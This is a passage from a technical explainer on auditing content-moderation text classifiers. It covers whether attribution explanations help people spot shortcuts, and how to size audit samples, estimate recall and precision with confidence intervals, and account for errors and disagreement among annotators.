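With *s* = 0.5% and *n* = 50, this is 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.78. The reader has a 78% chance of never seeing a shortcut that occurs in 5,000 messages a day.

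| Explanations read | Shortcut in 0.1% of messages | In 0.5% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 200 | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 600 | 55% | 5% | practically 0% |

These figures are optimistic because the shortcut is counted as found the first time it appears. A strange word in one message could be a coincidence, so a reader would probably need to see it again before suspecting a pattern. If 0.5% of messages contain the shortcut, someone who reads 50 messages has only a 2.6% chance of seeing it at least twice.

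Reading explanations only for flagged messages can make reviewers more likely to find a shortcut. If the shortcut plays a part in 600 of the 12,000 messages flagged each day, or 5%, a reviewer who reads the explanations for 50 randomly chosen flagged messages has only an 8% chance of missing it. But some shortcuts make a classifier let violations through, for instance because a message opens with a polite greeting, and reviewers who read only flagged messages won't see those violations.

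Generalising correctly from words the reader has seen is also hard. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, began with a single film review in which SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader would naturally conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". They turned both ideas into rules and checked them against SHAP scores from many other reviews. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 was right 3.1% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it had to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, from which a reader can learn little except that such words rarely count against a film. Function words such as "the" and "of" scored between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

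Zhou and colleagues' ExSum framework uses three measures to evaluate such rules. Coverage is the share of words to which a rule applies. Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range the rule predicts. Sharpness is one minus the probability that a randomly chosen word's score would fall in that range. Widening the range therefore raises validity but lowers sharpness.

They then used these measures to assess what a reader might conclude from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Rules based on a prior belief about how the model ought to work had low validity, because the beliefs were mostly wrong. Rules based on the range of scores in the examples did somewhat better, but with 10 examples only one combination of rule and selection method had a validity above 80%, and its rule was about function words. Giving each word its own range worked better still, but 30 examples produced more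 than 500 rules, with very different ranges for similar words, so nobody could understand the model from them.

Zhou and colleagues used 300 sentences and about three hours of work to write nine rules that covered every word and had 89.4% validity on new sentences. However, the score ranges the rules allowed were so wide that a random score would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues unexpectedly found that the scores of function words leaned positive, and they traced this to the model's tendency to give ungrammatical sentences more negative predictions. SHAP creates such sentences when it masks words like "the", so it isn't clear how much this tendency matters for reviews that people write. ExSum also summarises attribution scores, not the model's decisions, so it would summarise unfaithful scores just as well.

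### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. Researchers call this simulatability and test it in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer to a new text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the model's answer and an explanation, then predict the model's answer to an edited version.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four phases:

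1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's answers to 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers to the same new cases again.

The difference between the two rounds of predictions measures what the explanations added. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases between right and wrong model predictions. Otherwise, participants could have scored well on an accurate model by judging the reviews themselves, without learning anything about the model.

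On film reviews, participants predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time before they saw explanations. Their accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage point with LIME, which showed them five words with their weights (95% confidence interval about −8.6 to +10.6). None of the other four types of explanation made a significant difference on text either. These results are not good evidence of a benefit, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

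LIME did raise accuracy on the income records, by 11.3 points. These records have a fixed set of fields, such as age or education, and a person can learn what each one does. A word's meaning depends more on its context, which may be why LIME helped less with reviews. The other significant improvement, of 9.5 points, was in counterfactual simulation with text and records combined. It came from a model that classifies each case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one, so a service would have to replace its classifier to benefit. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance if no explanation had any effect, so both results need confirmation.

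Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. They rated a combination of four explanation types among the best, though it did not clearly improve their predictions. So a head of moderation may sincerely say that highlights make the classifier easier to understand without being any better at predicting what it will do.

More recent work applies the same tests to language models' explanations of their own decisions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the predictions that people and AI judges make before and after seeing such explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare explanations that put word scores into sentences with reasons the model gives in its own words. Users may rate a model's own explanation highly because it is fluent and persuasive,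 so their ratings are an especially poor substitute for these tests.

### Recognising a faulty model

A moderation team may not need to predict a model's every decision if it can recognise a model that should not go into use. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could do this, using models that classified images rather than text. Of the 200 participants, about half had trained a machine-learning model before.

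The participants judged models that identified dog breeds. Some models were sound, and others had learned to rely on a planted shortcut. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of these images then moved into the class linked to the shortcut. They told only one of the two groups of participants about possible shortcuts. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

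Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, SmoothGrad highlights, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "striped". The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Not told of shortcuts: sound / faulty model | Told of shortcuts: sound / faulty model |
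|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been told of possible shortcuts. The explanations did lower the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that is undecided about a faulty model may well use it. Influential training images also lowered the rating of the sound model, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV results gave the faulty model a median below 3.

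It isn't clear how far this carries over to text. A highlighted word is easy to see, unlike the blurred background that Adebayo and colleagues used as one of their shortcuts, which attribution methods struggled to reveal. But the reader still has to recognise the word as a shortcut, and the "fit" example shows how hard that can be. A reader could also suspect a shortcut that the model doesn't use, because the attribution methods also highlighted planted tags in images when the model did not rely on them.

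Highlights have helped people find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Adebayo and colleagues note that such successes often involve shortcuts the researchers already knew about or suspected. They advise anyone who suspects a shortcut to look at explanations for inputs that contain it, and for the class it is supposed to indicate.

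*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly and confidently classified an Amazon review as negative, but LIME's top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". This raised the suspicion that the model relied on words unrelated to sentiment, and tests with edited reviews confirmed it. When the researchers removed some of these words, the model classified the review as positive, although it still contained complaints such as "too slow". When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review without changing its meaning, the model classified that review as negative.

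### Letting software judge the words

Nobody can inspect the top words of 12,000 flagged messages a day by hand. Tung and colleagues developed TOKI, a program that inspects top words automatically. It labels a correct prediction trustworthy if the words that contributed most to it are related in meaning to the predicted class.

TOKI first builds a list of keywords for each class. It runs an attribution method on training texts that the model classified correctly and collects the most influential words. It then groups these words by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps the groups whose average meaning is close enough to the class name. Grouping lets TOKI include words that are only indirectly related to the class name. For example, "extension" has little to do with "computer", but it is close to "file", which is related to "computer".

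For a new prediction, TOKI matches each influential word with the most similar word in the class's collection and counts it as related if that word is a keyword. Six embedding methods vote on the answer. TOKI then adds up the attribution scores of the related and unrelated words, and accepts the prediction if

total score of related words ≥ total score of unrelated words

Tung and colleagues compared TOKI's output with human judgements of about 8,000 predictions. With LIME as the attribution method, TOKI flagged 64 to 78% of the predictions that people had judged untrustworthy, depending on the dataset, and classed 94 to 97% of the others as trustworthy. Using the model's confidence instead worked much less well.

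TOKI's warnings are less useful when untrustworthy predictions are rare, because a larger share of the warnings are false. In the hate-speech data, 304 of 3,306 predictions were untrustworthy, and TOKI's rates imply about 201 correct warnings and 117 false ones. Among reports of software problems, 45 of 2,232 predictions were untrustworthy, which implies about 31 correct warnings and 81 false ones.

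The human judgements in this comparison measured plausibility. In the hate-speech data, a prediction counted as trustworthy if annotators had marked at least half of LIME's top ten words as evidence. A high score therefore shows that TOKI can reproduce people's judgements of highlighted words. If LIME picks plausible words that the model did not use, TOKI and people will both rate the prediction as trustworthy.

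The word "fit" shows why agreement with people is not enough. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review of wiper blades as negative, and the top scores are 0.30 for "fit", 0.15 for "terrible" and 0.10 for "returned". If TOKI counts only "terrible" and "returned" as related to the negative class, the related words total 0.25 and the unrelated word scores 0.30, so TOKI rejects a correct prediction that uses a valid pattern. Tung and colleagues did not test this case, and TOKI might accept "fit" because their definition of relatedness includes opposites. But under that definition, "excellent" would also be an acceptable reason to call a review negative.

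For moderation, approving a bad reason is the more worrying error. The names of social groups often appear in discussions of hate speech, so an embedding may place "muslim" or "gay" close to the hate-speech class. If a classifier then removed a post because it named one of these groups, TOKI could approve that reason. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can carry biases from their training data, and they use several to reduce the effect, but voting would not remove a bias that most of the embeddings share.

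TOKI also applies only to correct predictions, so someone has to know the right answer before using it. Tung and colleagues suggest using it to monitor systems in operation, where the right answer is usually unknown. In that setting, a favorable TOKI result would not distinguish the hypothetical service's 8,000 correctly flagged messages from the 4,000 wrongly flagged ones.

The best evidence that TOKI's word lists contain real information about a model comes from a different experiment, in which Tung and colleagues used the lists to choose word substitutions that might change the model's answer. On Amazon reviews, these attacks succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 19% for an established method, and they did at least as well as that method on all ten other datasets. TOKI may therefore be more useful for finding weaknesses to test than for certifying individual decisions.

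### Building a classifier from features that people can apply

All these methods try to interpret a classifier after training. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) propose building a new classifier from features with written definitions, such as "contains a final game score". A person can then apply the same definitions to a disputed text.

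A language model proposes the features after comparing texts that are similar but have different labels. Some features are search patterns that a program can apply exactly. Others require reading, and two further language models apply those independently. The procedure keeps a feature only if the two sets of answers reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

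If two annotators each find a feature in 20% of texts, they would agree on 68% of texts by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69, just below the threshold. A feature that passes must also improve predictions beyond what the already accepted features achieve. This discourages features that merely restate the label. One text classifier in the study, built with an older method, recognised sports news largely through the feature "mention of athlete or sports team", which explains almost nothing.

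People took part only afterwards, when 232 raters checked the results. On two tasks, pairs of raters who applied the new features reached average kappas of 0.69 and 0.68, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for the older method's features. But agreement between language models can overstate agreement between people. For five features that required reading, the average kappa was 0.75 between the models and 0.39 between people. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

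Clearer features also reduced accuracy. Across ten tasks, the new classifiers averaged 0.708 in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes), against 0.790 for the best method that used unnamed features. The gap was largest for deceptive reviews, at 0.600 against 0.870. Wang and colleagues say their approach suits tasks that people can describe with rules, and warn that explicit features are easier to evade by rephrasing.

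For the invented service, such a classifier would remove some of the guesswork about which features the decisions depend on, but it would not settle whether those features are acceptable. The procedure could admit "contains the word 'gay'" as a feature if it helped to predict the labels, because any two annotators would agree on which messages have it. However, the head of moderation could see it in a list of perhaps twenty features and remove it before the classifier handled any messages.

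## How large an audit sample must be

Even a classifier whose features everyone accepts makes mistakes. The invented service claims a recall of at least 75% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, and it can check this only by counting errors in an audit sample. Annotators make errors too, but if we assume for now that every reference label is correct, the estimates can be wrong only because of which messages happened to be sampled.

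Random sampling gives every message the same chance of selection, so the auditor can calculate how far off the estimates are likely to be. A random sample of 1,000 of the service's messages would contain about 10 violations, though anything from 4 to 17 would be normal. If it contains 10 and the classifier flagged 8 of them, the estimated recall is 80%. That matches the true recall, but the auditor can't know that. The estimate depends on only 10 messages, because recall concerns only violations and the other 990 messages don't help.

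### From a count to an interval

The binomial model treats each violation in the sample as an independent trial that the classifier passes with probability *r*, its true recall. If the sample contains *n* violations, the chance that the classifier caught exactly *k* of them is

P(k) = C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

A classifier with 80% recall catches exactly 8 of 10 positive cases in only 30% of samples, and all 10 in 11%.

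If the classifier catches 8 out of 10 violations, the lower limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is the recall at which catching 8 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the recall at which catching 8 or fewer would have that probability. These limits are 44% and 97%, so after 1,000 labels, the service can't rule out that its classifier misses more than half of all violations.

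The interval in most introductory textbooks, the Wald interval, assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. Here it runs from 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this with a small correction that pulls the estimate towards 50%:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96, and the result is 49% to 94%.

The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters most when the sample is small and the score is high. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of models whose true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model got every question right, the interval shrank to a single point, implying no uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications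 to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that when recall or precision was high and there were fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes as low as 60%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong data. Wilson intervals are narrower than exact ones, but their coverage can fall slightly below 95%. The coverage of exact intervals never falls below 95%, so they are safer for a service that has promised a regulator 95% confidence.

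### Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report precision and recall. Estimating recall takes much more labeling than estimating precision, because it also requires labels for messages that the classifier let through.

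Suppose the service draws 400 of the 12,000 flagged messages and 267 turn out to be violations. The 95% interval for precision runs from 62% to 71%, or about 5 points either way. This margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of flagged messages. It would be practically the same if the service drew the 400 from all 372,000 messages it flags in March.

These 400 labels are also enough to settle the claim about false positives. If 62% to 71% of flagged messages are violations, the classifier wrongly flags between about 3,400 and 4,600 of the 990,000 innocent messages a day. That is a false-positive rate between 0.35% and 0.46%, which is within the 0.5% limit.

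For recall, the service also draws 3,000 of the 988,000 unflagged messages, and finds 6 missed violations. Its estimate is

recall = 12,000 × precision / (12,000 × precision + 988,000 × miss rate)

where the miss rate is the share of unflagged messages that are violations. Six in 3,000 is 0.2%, but the exact interval runs from 0.07% to 0.43%, which implies between 725 and 4,300 missed violations a day. If the service takes its 8,000 catches as known, recall lies between about 65% and 92%. Letting precision vary over its interval as well only widens this range to 63% to 92%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 6 messages.

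Separate sampling therefore helps much more with precision than with recall. A simple random sample of 3,400 messages would contain about 34 violations. If the classifier had caught 27 of them, the interval for recall would be 62% to 91%, nearly the same as before. But the sample would contain only about 41 flagged messages, which would leave precision uncertain by about 14 points either way.

The audit does not support a claim of 75% recall, even though true recall is 80%. To support that claim, the upper limit on missed violations must fall to 2,667 a day. A sample of about 23,000 unflagged messages would give the service an even chance of reaching that limit, because about half of all samples contain more misses than average. A 90% chance would require about 55,000 messages.

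### When the sample contains no errors

A classifier that makes no errors on an audit sample may still make errors on other texts. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three: with 95% confidence, the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. The exact two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

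Each benchmark in Delaunay's audit of decision models contained 300 texts. Suppose 150 of the texts in a test of that size are harmless and a classifier flags none of them. Its false-positive rate could still be 2.4%, which would mean nearly 24,000 wrong flags a day on the invented service's 990,000 innocent messages. The service's actual classifier wrongly flags 4,000 messages a day, yet it would flag none of the 150 harmless texts 55% of the time.

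Once a classifier is in use, the number of flags alone can give a tighter upper limit on its false-positive rate. The service flags 12,000 messages a day, so that rate would be only 1.2% even if every flag were wrong. A customer choosing a classifier before deployment doesn't have that figure and can easily be too reassured by a test that finds no errors. *LatentMD* (2026), which measures formatting failures in text from language models, avoids this problem by reporting an interval of 0 to 2.1% when a model had no failures in about 180 trials.

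### Rare violations and small groups

Anglin calculates how many cases an audit needs for a given margin. For a recall of 80%, a margin of 5 points either way takes 245 violations, and halving the margin takes four times as many. These are violations, not messages, so a random sample has to be much larger:

| Margin around a recall of 80% | Violations needed | Messages to label if 10% are violations | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
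|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 61 | 610 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| ±5 points | 245 | 2,450 | 24,500 | 245,000 |
| ±2.5 points | 983 | 9,830 | 98,300 | 983,000 |

The higher a classifier's recall, the fewer violations an audit needs for the same margin of error. At an expected recall of 95%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 93 violations. If a service plans its audit around 95% but finds a recall of 80%, the interval will be wider than planned.

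The claim also has to hold in each of the five largest languages. Suppose the smaller language, with 500 violations a day, has 50,000 messages a day. Those violations make up one in 2,000 messages across the whole service, so finding 245 of them would take a random sample of about 490,000 messages. Sampling within the language reduces this to 24,500, but doing the same for all five takes 122,500 labels.

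Checking several groups also makes it more likely that at least one interval misses its true value. If each of the five languages has its own 95% interval and the samples are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Using 99% intervals lowers the chance to below 5% but requires about 70% more labels for the same margins.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have faced the same problem for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of its own emails and documents and hand over the relevant ones, and many now use text classifiers to find them. To check how much a search missed, they often run an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the documents the search left out. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant. Elusion tests are becoming the preferred check partly because estimating recall is so burdensome when relevant documents are rare,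 according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists.

The elusion rate is easier to estimate mainly because it is less informative. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) points out that if 1% of documents are relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%. The invented service's classifier has an elusion rate of 0.2%, but if it caught only 4,000 violations a day instead of 8,000, the rate would be 0.6%, which still sounds low. The rate becomes informative only when it is multiplied by the number of discarded documents and the result is compared with the number of relevant documents found.

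Grossman and Cormack also criticise the common practice of reading about 2,400 documents to get a supposed 2% margin of error. The margin is 2% of all documents, not of the relevant ones. For the invented service, 2% of all messages is 20,000 a day, twice the total number of violations.

Another proposed use of 2,400 labels is for the lawyers to sample 400 documents that the search marked as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected, and 1,600 that the classifier excluded. An expert then labels all of them in random order without knowing which group each came from. Multiplying the proportion of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its group gives estimates of how many relevant documents the search found and missed, and so of recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also recommends sampling the reviewed documents, because an elusion sample alone can lead to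 an overestimate of recall. The method requires blind labelling, but *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) notes that lawyers seldom meet the requirement for independent judgements.

A 2023 patent case shows how people can misread an elusion test. One company searched its emails by keyword, then tested the roughly 590,000 documents left over by reading 2,397 of them, of which 2 were relevant. Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, calculated a rate of 0.08%, which implied about 530 missed documents once the pile had grown to 662,502. The exact confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000. The company then ran one more search at its opponent's request and found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

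Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, wrote that this raised questions about the reliability of the test and ordered the company to review the results of a further search. The order was reasonable, but the 28 documents don't show that anything was wrong with the sample. The sample included one document in 246, so it had an 89% chance of containing none of them. The test result was always compatible with hundreds of missed documents.

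Grossman and Cormack add that a search can have good recall and still miss an important type of document entirely. They therefore recommend drawing a random sample and also searching the discarded documents for types the search might have missed.

### Using scores to choose what to label

Many missed violations have scores just below the threshold. Auditors can take advantage of this with stratified sampling, which divides the unflagged messages into groups by score, samples each group separately, and weights the results by group size. Inaccurate scores make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimate, because people still label every sampled message.

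Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a keyword filter that caught only 33% of toxic comments. Among the comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. They aimed to estimate this share to within a fifth of its value, which would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. They used a second classifier to sort the comments into groups. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst didn't reduce the number at all. They recommend groups of equal size and a small pilot sample from each to show where further labels would be most useful.

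*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a similar test of a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Drawing 60 texts from each of ten score groups reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

Suppose 48,000 of the invented service's unflagged messages have scores close to the threshold, and these contain 1,700 of the 2,000 missed violations. The service labels 1,500 of these messages and 1,500 of the other 940,000. The standard error of its estimate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 490 missed violations, compared with about 810 if it had labeled 3,000 unflagged messages chosen at random. Random sampling would need 8,200 labels to reach the same standard error.

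But the low-scoring group contains 300 missed violations, and a sample of 1,500 has a 62% chance of including none of them. Finding none would still be consistent with about 2,300 missed violations in that group. The usual standard error formula would then give zero for this group, as if it had no violations, so the interval would be much too narrow. Stratification improves the estimate on average, but it can't rule out a large number of low-scoring violations.

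Score-weighted sampling, or importance sampling, gives each message its own chance of selection based on its score, then weights each sampled message by the inverse of that chance. A missed violation that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection therefore counts as 10,000 missed violations, so a single confident mistake by the classifier can distort the estimate. The method is unbiased only if every message the classifier could have misclassified has some chance of selection. Its efficiency depends on the scores, and *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that many neural networks give poorly calibrated scores, particularly for rare categories.

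Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratification with score-weighting by weighting the selection within each group. On images of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, the combination had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, score-weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better. On two other datasets, score-weighting alone did better than the combination. The best design for a particular classifier is hard to know in advance, and none of the six datasets consisted of text.

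### Adding machine labels

The service could also have a large language model label all 988,000 unflagged messages. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the missed violations and mislabels 0.5% of the other messages as violations. It would report about 1,800 real violations and 4,900 false ones, so its total would be more than three times the true number. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system of this kind in use and identifies the labeller's false positives as the main source of bias when violations are rare.

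Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct the machine labels:

estimate = average machine label on all messages + average of (human label − machine label) on the messages that people also read

In the example, the miss rate estimated from the machine labels is 0.68%. On a random sample that people also read, this estimate would be 0.48 percentage points too high on average, and subtracting that error gives the true rate of 0.20%. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the machine labels are, as long as people read a random sample of the same messages.

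But an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single audit, and bad machine labels can make that more likely. A modified version therefore multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ, so that bad labels count for less. If people read 3,000 messages, the combined estimate is as accurate as one from the following number of human labels alone:

| Innocent messages that the language model mislabels | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best possible weight |
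|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.05% | 8,600 | 10,200 |

When 0.5% of the machine labels are wrong, using them at full weight is worse than discarding them. The method saves many human labels only if the language model's false-positive rate is well below the 0.2% that the service is trying to measure.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. But software usually calculates the weight from the human labels, which in this example include only about 6 missed violations. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that with few labels, errors in the weight can exceed the benefit of the machine labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.14 for 50 human labels.

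Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval makes the interval too narrow. In an experiment with 20 labels, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. One solution is to split the labels in half, choose the weight on one half and calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

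*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of human labels. If the machine labels are uninformative, the audit needs as many human labels as an ordinary audit. For the five languages, *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) offers a method that uses labels from related groups to improve each group's correction. In a large annotation study, this method made the intervals considerably narrower when each group had few labels.

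### Looking early, tuning on the sample and related messages

All the intervals above assume that the service fixed the number of labels in advance. Auditors often check the results as they come in and stop once the numbers look good. If they make ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses the true value is about 19%. An auditor who stops at the first favourable result will tend to stop at a check where the interval misses.

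A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so auditors can stop whenever they like. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary intervals, which are valid only for a sample size set in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula for the margin after *n* labels:

margin = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

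After 400 labels the margin is 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the ordinary interval. Narrowing it to 5 takes about 4,000 labels. More elaborate formulas give narrower margins, but this formula's margin is too wide to be useful for a miss rate of 0.2%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to audits that combine machine scores with human labels and choose during the audit which texts people should read.

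Choosing the classifier's threshold on the audit sample is likely to make the measured false-positive rate too low. Suppose the service has 150 innocent messages and sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. The classifier then makes no false positives on the sample. But on average, one in 151 of all innocent messages would score above the threshold, which is a false-positive rate of 0.66%, or about 6,600 wrong flags a day. The service should choose the threshold on one sample and measure the error rates on another.

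Finally, auditors may count related messages as if they were independent. It is convenient to draw a few accounts and label everything they posted, since the annotator already knows the context. But if the classifier misunderstands one person's sarcasm, it will probably do so repeatedly. Anglin describes a standard correction, which divides the number of texts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

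Here *B* is the number of texts per person, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on texts by the same person. If 400 flagged messages come from 40 people and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The sample is equivalent to about 210 independent messages, and the margin for precision grows from about 5 points to more than 6. If each person sent the same spam message ten times, ρ is 1 and the sample is equivalent to only 40 independent messages. Drawing individual messages at random from the whole stream avoids the problem if the claim is only about messages in that stream.

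## Human labels as the reference, including errors and real disagreement

The sample sizes above are valid only if every reference label is correct. But annotators misread some messages, and they disagree about others even after reading them carefully. Either problem can change an audit's result by more than sampling error does.

### How annotators produce a label

For a moderation audit, a careful procedure looks roughly like this:

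1. The service writes guidelines that say what counts as a violation, with explanations and borderline examples.
2. Annotators study the guidelines and practise on texts whose labels experts have already settled.
3. At least two annotators label each text without seeing each other's answers.
4. An adjudicator, usually someone with more experience, decides the texts on which they differ.
5. Where the differences expose a gap in the guidelines, the service fills it, and annotators relabel the affected texts.

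Annotation guidelines can be very long. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 300-page set that Facebook's moderators used, and points out that annotators need training to apply such rules and enough time per text to consult them.

Annotators also shouldn't know what the classifier decided. Someone who knows it let a message through will expect the message to be harmless. Suppose this expectation makes annotators overlook 3 of the 6 violations the classifier missed in the invented service's sample of 3,000 unflagged messages. The estimated recall then rises from 80% to 89%, although the classifier is no better. Besides hiding the score, the service should mix the flagged and unflagged samples, because annotators who receive them in separate batches will soon notice that one batch contains hardly any violations.

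### Measuring agreement

When two people label the same texts, the simplest check is how often they agree. This figure is almost useless when violations are rare. Take 1,000 texts:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator passes | 5 | 985 |

The annotators agree on 990 texts, or 99%. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 texts that at least one of them flagged.

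Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is much lower. If each annotator still flagged 1% of texts but picked them at random, they would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.02% of texts. The observed agreement is 99%, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who have both labelled every text. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and for graded categories, where confusing "mild" with "severe" counts as worse than confusing "mild" with "moderate". Alpha is defined through disagreement:

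α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels for the same text differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example, D_o is 1%. The pool of 2,000 labels contains 20 flags, so D_e is 1.98% and alpha is 0.495, practically the same as kappa.

Both statistics depend on how common the category is. If each annotator had flagged 500 of the 1,000 texts and they still agreed on 99%, kappa would be 0.98. A rule such as "kappa must exceed 0.7" is therefore much harder to meet on a random sample of messages than on a test set that is half violations.

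High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. If neither annotator knows a new slang name for a drug, both will pass every message that uses it and agree perfectly. A service could also raise kappa by adopting a crude rule, such as counting every message with a swear word as a violation. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the annotators may be careless or the texts may be unclear. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) criticises kappa and alpha for conflating ambiguity with unreliability.

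Kappa also doesn't measure how much a disagreement affects the audit. Suppose a classifier flagged exactly the 5 texts that both annotators flagged. Its recall is 100% if a violation requires flags from both annotators, 50% if the first annotator's labels are the reference, and 33% if a flag from either annotator is enough.

### When the labels are wrong

Consider texts that do have a right answer. If a classifier is right with probability *c* and a two-way label is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

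measured accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

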